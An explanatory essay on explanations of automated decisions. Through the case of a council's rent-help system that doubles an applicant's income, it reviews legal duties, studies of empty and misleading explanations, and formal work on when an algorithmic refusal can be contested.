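| US credit notice | Yes | No |
| GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes | Disputed: Górski says yes |

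On appeal, the law requires a justification for the decision, while in employment cases, in American credit notices and under the GDPR it requires a causal explanation. Agency review requires both, and Górski wants European lenders to have to provide both too. A lender cannot meet any of the duties it owes directly to a rejected borrower by giving a good reason that played no part in the decision.

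## What people affected by a decision can do with the account they get

A letter explaining a decision can meet every legal requirement and still be of little use to the person who receives it. She may want to understand the decision, correct a mistake in her file, change her circumstances so that she qualifies next time, or argue that the rule is wrong. Different accounts help with different aims, and some only make her more willing to accept the outcome.

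### One refusal and five letters

Suppose Rosa, who earns £1,200 a month, asks her council for help with the rent. The council's system refuses anyone with a monthly income over £1,600. It counts one of Rosa's payslips twice, records her income as £2,400 and refuses her. The council could send any of these letters, each of which accurately describes what the system did or what the rent fund is for.

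| Content of the letter | What Rosa can do with it |
|---|---|
| The system found that she did not meet the conditions | Accept the refusal, or appeal without knowing what to argue |
| The fund is small, so the council reserves it for the households with the lowest incomes | Argue that the council should consider rent as well as income |
| She would have qualified if her recorded income had been £800 lower | Try to reduce her income |
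| The system recorded her income as £2,400 | Send her payslips and have the figure corrected |
| The limit is £1,600 for every household, whatever its size | Argue that the limit should be higher for families |

The third letter could harm Rosa, who might cut her hours until she earned only £400, when she had qualified all along. The second letter gives a good justification for the council's policy, but she may conclude from it that other people are poorer than she is. To justify refusing Rosa in particular, the council would have to mention her income, and she would then see the mistake. Kolářová and Schmude want people to be able to challenge justifications, and here that depends on including the facts the system used.

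A rationalisation would be worse than any of these letters. If an official said Rosa was refused because of her savings, but the real reason was something else, she could prove she had no savings and still be refused.

### Feeling that a human decision makes sense

If an official had refused Rosa without using a system, she might have felt less need for an account. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested whether people overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, using a method from research on how well people understand mechanical devices. People tend to think they know how a device works until they have to explain it in detail, and then they rate their understanding lower. The size of the drop measures how much they had overestimated it.

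Bonezzi and his co-authors ran three online experiments with about 400 people each. Some participants read about a judge assessing whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist looking for osteoarthritis in scans. Others read about an algorithm doing the same job. Everyone rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7, half before trying to explain it and half afterwards. The researchers told them to write "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

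| Decision | Human decider, before explaining | Human decider, after explaining | Algorithm, before explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Scan | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Average ratings were 1.8 to 2.2 points lower after participants explained a human decision, but only 0.6 to 1.2 points lower after they explained an algorithm's. The advantage over algorithms almost disappeared for judges, but a gap of 0.8 points remained for recruiters.

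Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens partly because people imagine how they would decide and assume others decide the same way. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Those who heard it was easy had a larger illusion of understanding the judge (a drop of 1.38 points, compared with 0.48), but their illusion about the algorithm did not change significantly. In a further experiment, asking participants what made them different from a radiologist reduced the illusion about the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

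This helps explain why people ask for transparency from AI more often than from officials, but it doesn't settle how much either should provide. The results also don't show how well judges know their own reasons, because the participants were outsiders with no information about how any particular judge decided.

People may have other grounds for trusting experts. Emma Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, points out that judges have had to succeed in a long and competitive career. She thinks an algorithm with a proven record could earn similar trust. But neither a good record nor a feeling that she understood how officials think would help Rosa find the duplicated payslip.

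### Reasons that persuade without content

Rosa's first letter gives no real reason, but it might still discourage her from appealing. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the most famous evidence that empty reasons can persuade people. Experimenters approached 120 people at a university photocopier and asked to use it first. They gave some people no reason, told others that they were in a rush, and gave the rest the reason "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

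| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

In this experiment, an empty reason worked as well as a real one only for small favours, a limit that popular accounts often leave out, and each of those groups had only 15 or 16 people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the small and large favours. Agreement was then 37.5% with no reason and 50% with an empty one, but the standard error of that difference was about 11 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

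Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three more photocopier studies and found that people did pay attention to the reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick. Two of the studies included Langer's own requests, and neither reproduced her result. However, Folkes did not copy the original study exactly, and Langer and her co-authors replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

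Help with the rent matters far more than a turn at a photocopier, so even on Langer's theory we would expect Rosa to read her letter carefully. She also can't just say no, as the people at the photocopier could. The important question in her case is whether an empty reason makes her less likely to appeal.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews earlier studies of empty explanations from AI systems, which had mixed results. In Eiband and colleagues' study of a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations increased trust as much as real ones did. But Liu found that empty explanations increased trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human. Lee and colleagues found something similar when people judged whether online moderators were biased. If people already feel that they understand human deciders, they may supply for themselves what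 an official's empty reason leaves out.

Shymanski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 189 people learned to choose the best age for someone to start claiming an American state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the correct answers. One group also received empty explanations, for example that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. Another group received explanations that gave a reason, for example that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A third group received no explanations.

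In a test afterwards, people who had received real explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years per choice, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between real and empty explanations was statistically significant. But people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were real or empty, so a council that surveyed claimants about its letters might not discover that the letters were useless.

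The participants were learning a task and had no decision to challenge. The experiment also can't show whether people do better with causal explanations or justifications, because the useful explanations were both. A long life expectancy was both why the calculator recommended claiming later and a good reason to claim later. To compare the two, researchers could give claimants like Rosa either the council's justification or the facts the system used, and count how many found the mistake.

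False explanations can mislead experts too. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), researchers showed 41 specialists different explanations of the same black-box model. Some explanations led specialists to trust the model, though those who saw how it really worked did not. Trust depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race or gender, which an institution hiding discrimination would leave out.

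In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), participants did not trust a very inaccurate classifier, whatever explanation came with it. This is somewhat reassuring, but they were labelling examples themselves and could see when the classifier was wrong, whereas Rosa sees only one decision. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) suggests that people tolerate errors more readily when a process seems transparent and lets them take part. That could make Rosa less likely to look for the error in her own case, although the study relied on self-reported trust.

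Language models can also write moral justifications that people rate highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults compare moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them who had written each one. Participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of a New York Times ethics columnist. These ratings measure how good the reasoning seems to readers. If a council used such a model to defend its refusals, Rosa might receive an excellent argument for helping the poorest households first and still not learn that the system had used double her actual income.

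### When a decision is open to challenge

An account that helps someone argue may not show that the decision should change. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out formally what would show this. It distinguishes recourse, where a person accepts the decision and tries to qualify next time, from contestability, where she argues that the decision was wrong. Rosa would be seeking recourse if she cut her hours, and contesting the decision if she sent in her payslips.

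Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decider's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It therefore chooses a threshold, τ, and lends when the chance of repayment seems higher than that. This gives three decisions to compare:

- The ideal decision is to lend if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The warranted decision is to lend if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true chance of repayment for someone with the applicant's features, x.
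- The actual decision is to lend if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the information in the file, which may contain mistakes.

A decision is "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the warranted one, and "normatively contestable" if it differs from the ideal one. Suppose a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment, and its model puts Steve's chance at 75% when it is really 85%. Its refusal of a loan is therefore epistemically contestable. If his true chance were 70%, refusal would be warranted. It would still be normatively contestable if he would in fact have repaid, though he could hardly prove that beforehand.

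Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanation tools cannot establish either kind of error. The tools can show that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but not that it is wrong about the applicant.

This example slightly adapts one of their counterexamples. A bank gives each applicant a financial score between 0 and 1, which happens to equal the true chance of repayment, and it lends when the estimated chance is above 50%. Its faulty model estimates that chance by doubling any score below 0.5. Omar scores 0.20. The bank refuses him and explains that he would have got the loan with a score of 0.26.

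| | Omar | Someone who scores 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repayment | 20% | 26% |
| Model's estimate | 40% | 52% |
| Actual decision | Refuse | Lend |
| Warranted decision | Refuse | Refuse |

The explanation Omar received was completely accurate about the model. He can fairly complain that two such similar people should get the same decision, but the bank's mistake would be lending to the other person, so correcting it would not get Omar a loan.

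Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for LIME and for Anchors, a tool that searches for conditions that are enough to determine a model's decision in similar cases. LIME might show that a higher income lowers an applicant's score when it should raise the score. That would reveal an error in the model's estimates, but every decision about similar applicants could still be right.

They also give an example from real German credit data, in which a model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for more money should not normally make a loan easier to get. The researchers chose this applicant because the change needed was the smallest they found. The model was also poor, since it was right in 68% of test cases and approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

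The proofs show that such an explanation is not enough to establish that a refusal was wrong, but in practice an applicant may only need to persuade someone to review the decision. A bank would struggle to defend refusing to lend 1,344 while being willing to lend 1,382, even if nobody could yet say which decision was the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such conflicts can be a starting point, but consider them weak evidence because most models make errors somewhere.

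They also set discrimination aside and focus on errors of fact and prediction, so their proofs do not weaken the argument that people need to know what a decision was based on.

### Evidence that could change the outcome

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that the decider used incorrect information, as in Rosa's case. She would need to see her data and, ideally, try other values in the system. If she entered £1,200 and the system approved her, the council could hardly reject that result while still relying on the system. Freiesleben and colleagues think European data protection law may already give people a right to this kind of access.

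Another is disagreement between equally good models. A bank can train many models on the same records and get almost the same accuracy from each, but they may disagree about individuals because of arbitrary choices made during training. Suppose that 60 out of 100 such models would refuse Steve and 40 would approve him. If approval is warranted, 60 are wrong about him, and if refusal is warranted, 40 are. A bank that picked one at random therefore had at least a 40% chance of picking a model that was wrong about him. In general:

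chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse)

This minimum is never more than 50%, so on its own it cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. It seems a better reason for having a person review the case than for reversing the decision automatically.

The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the system never used. If software flags a student for cheating, the student might produce early drafts or handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available evidence, adding more will not increase the expected number of wrong decisions. Real systems fall short of that ideal, and they often cannot take in a new kind of evidence, in which case the student has to convince a person that the drafts matter.

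A justification can help people decide what evidence to send. If the council explained that its fund exists to prevent evictions, Rosa would know to send a warning letter from her landlord, even if the council hadn't asked for one on the application form.
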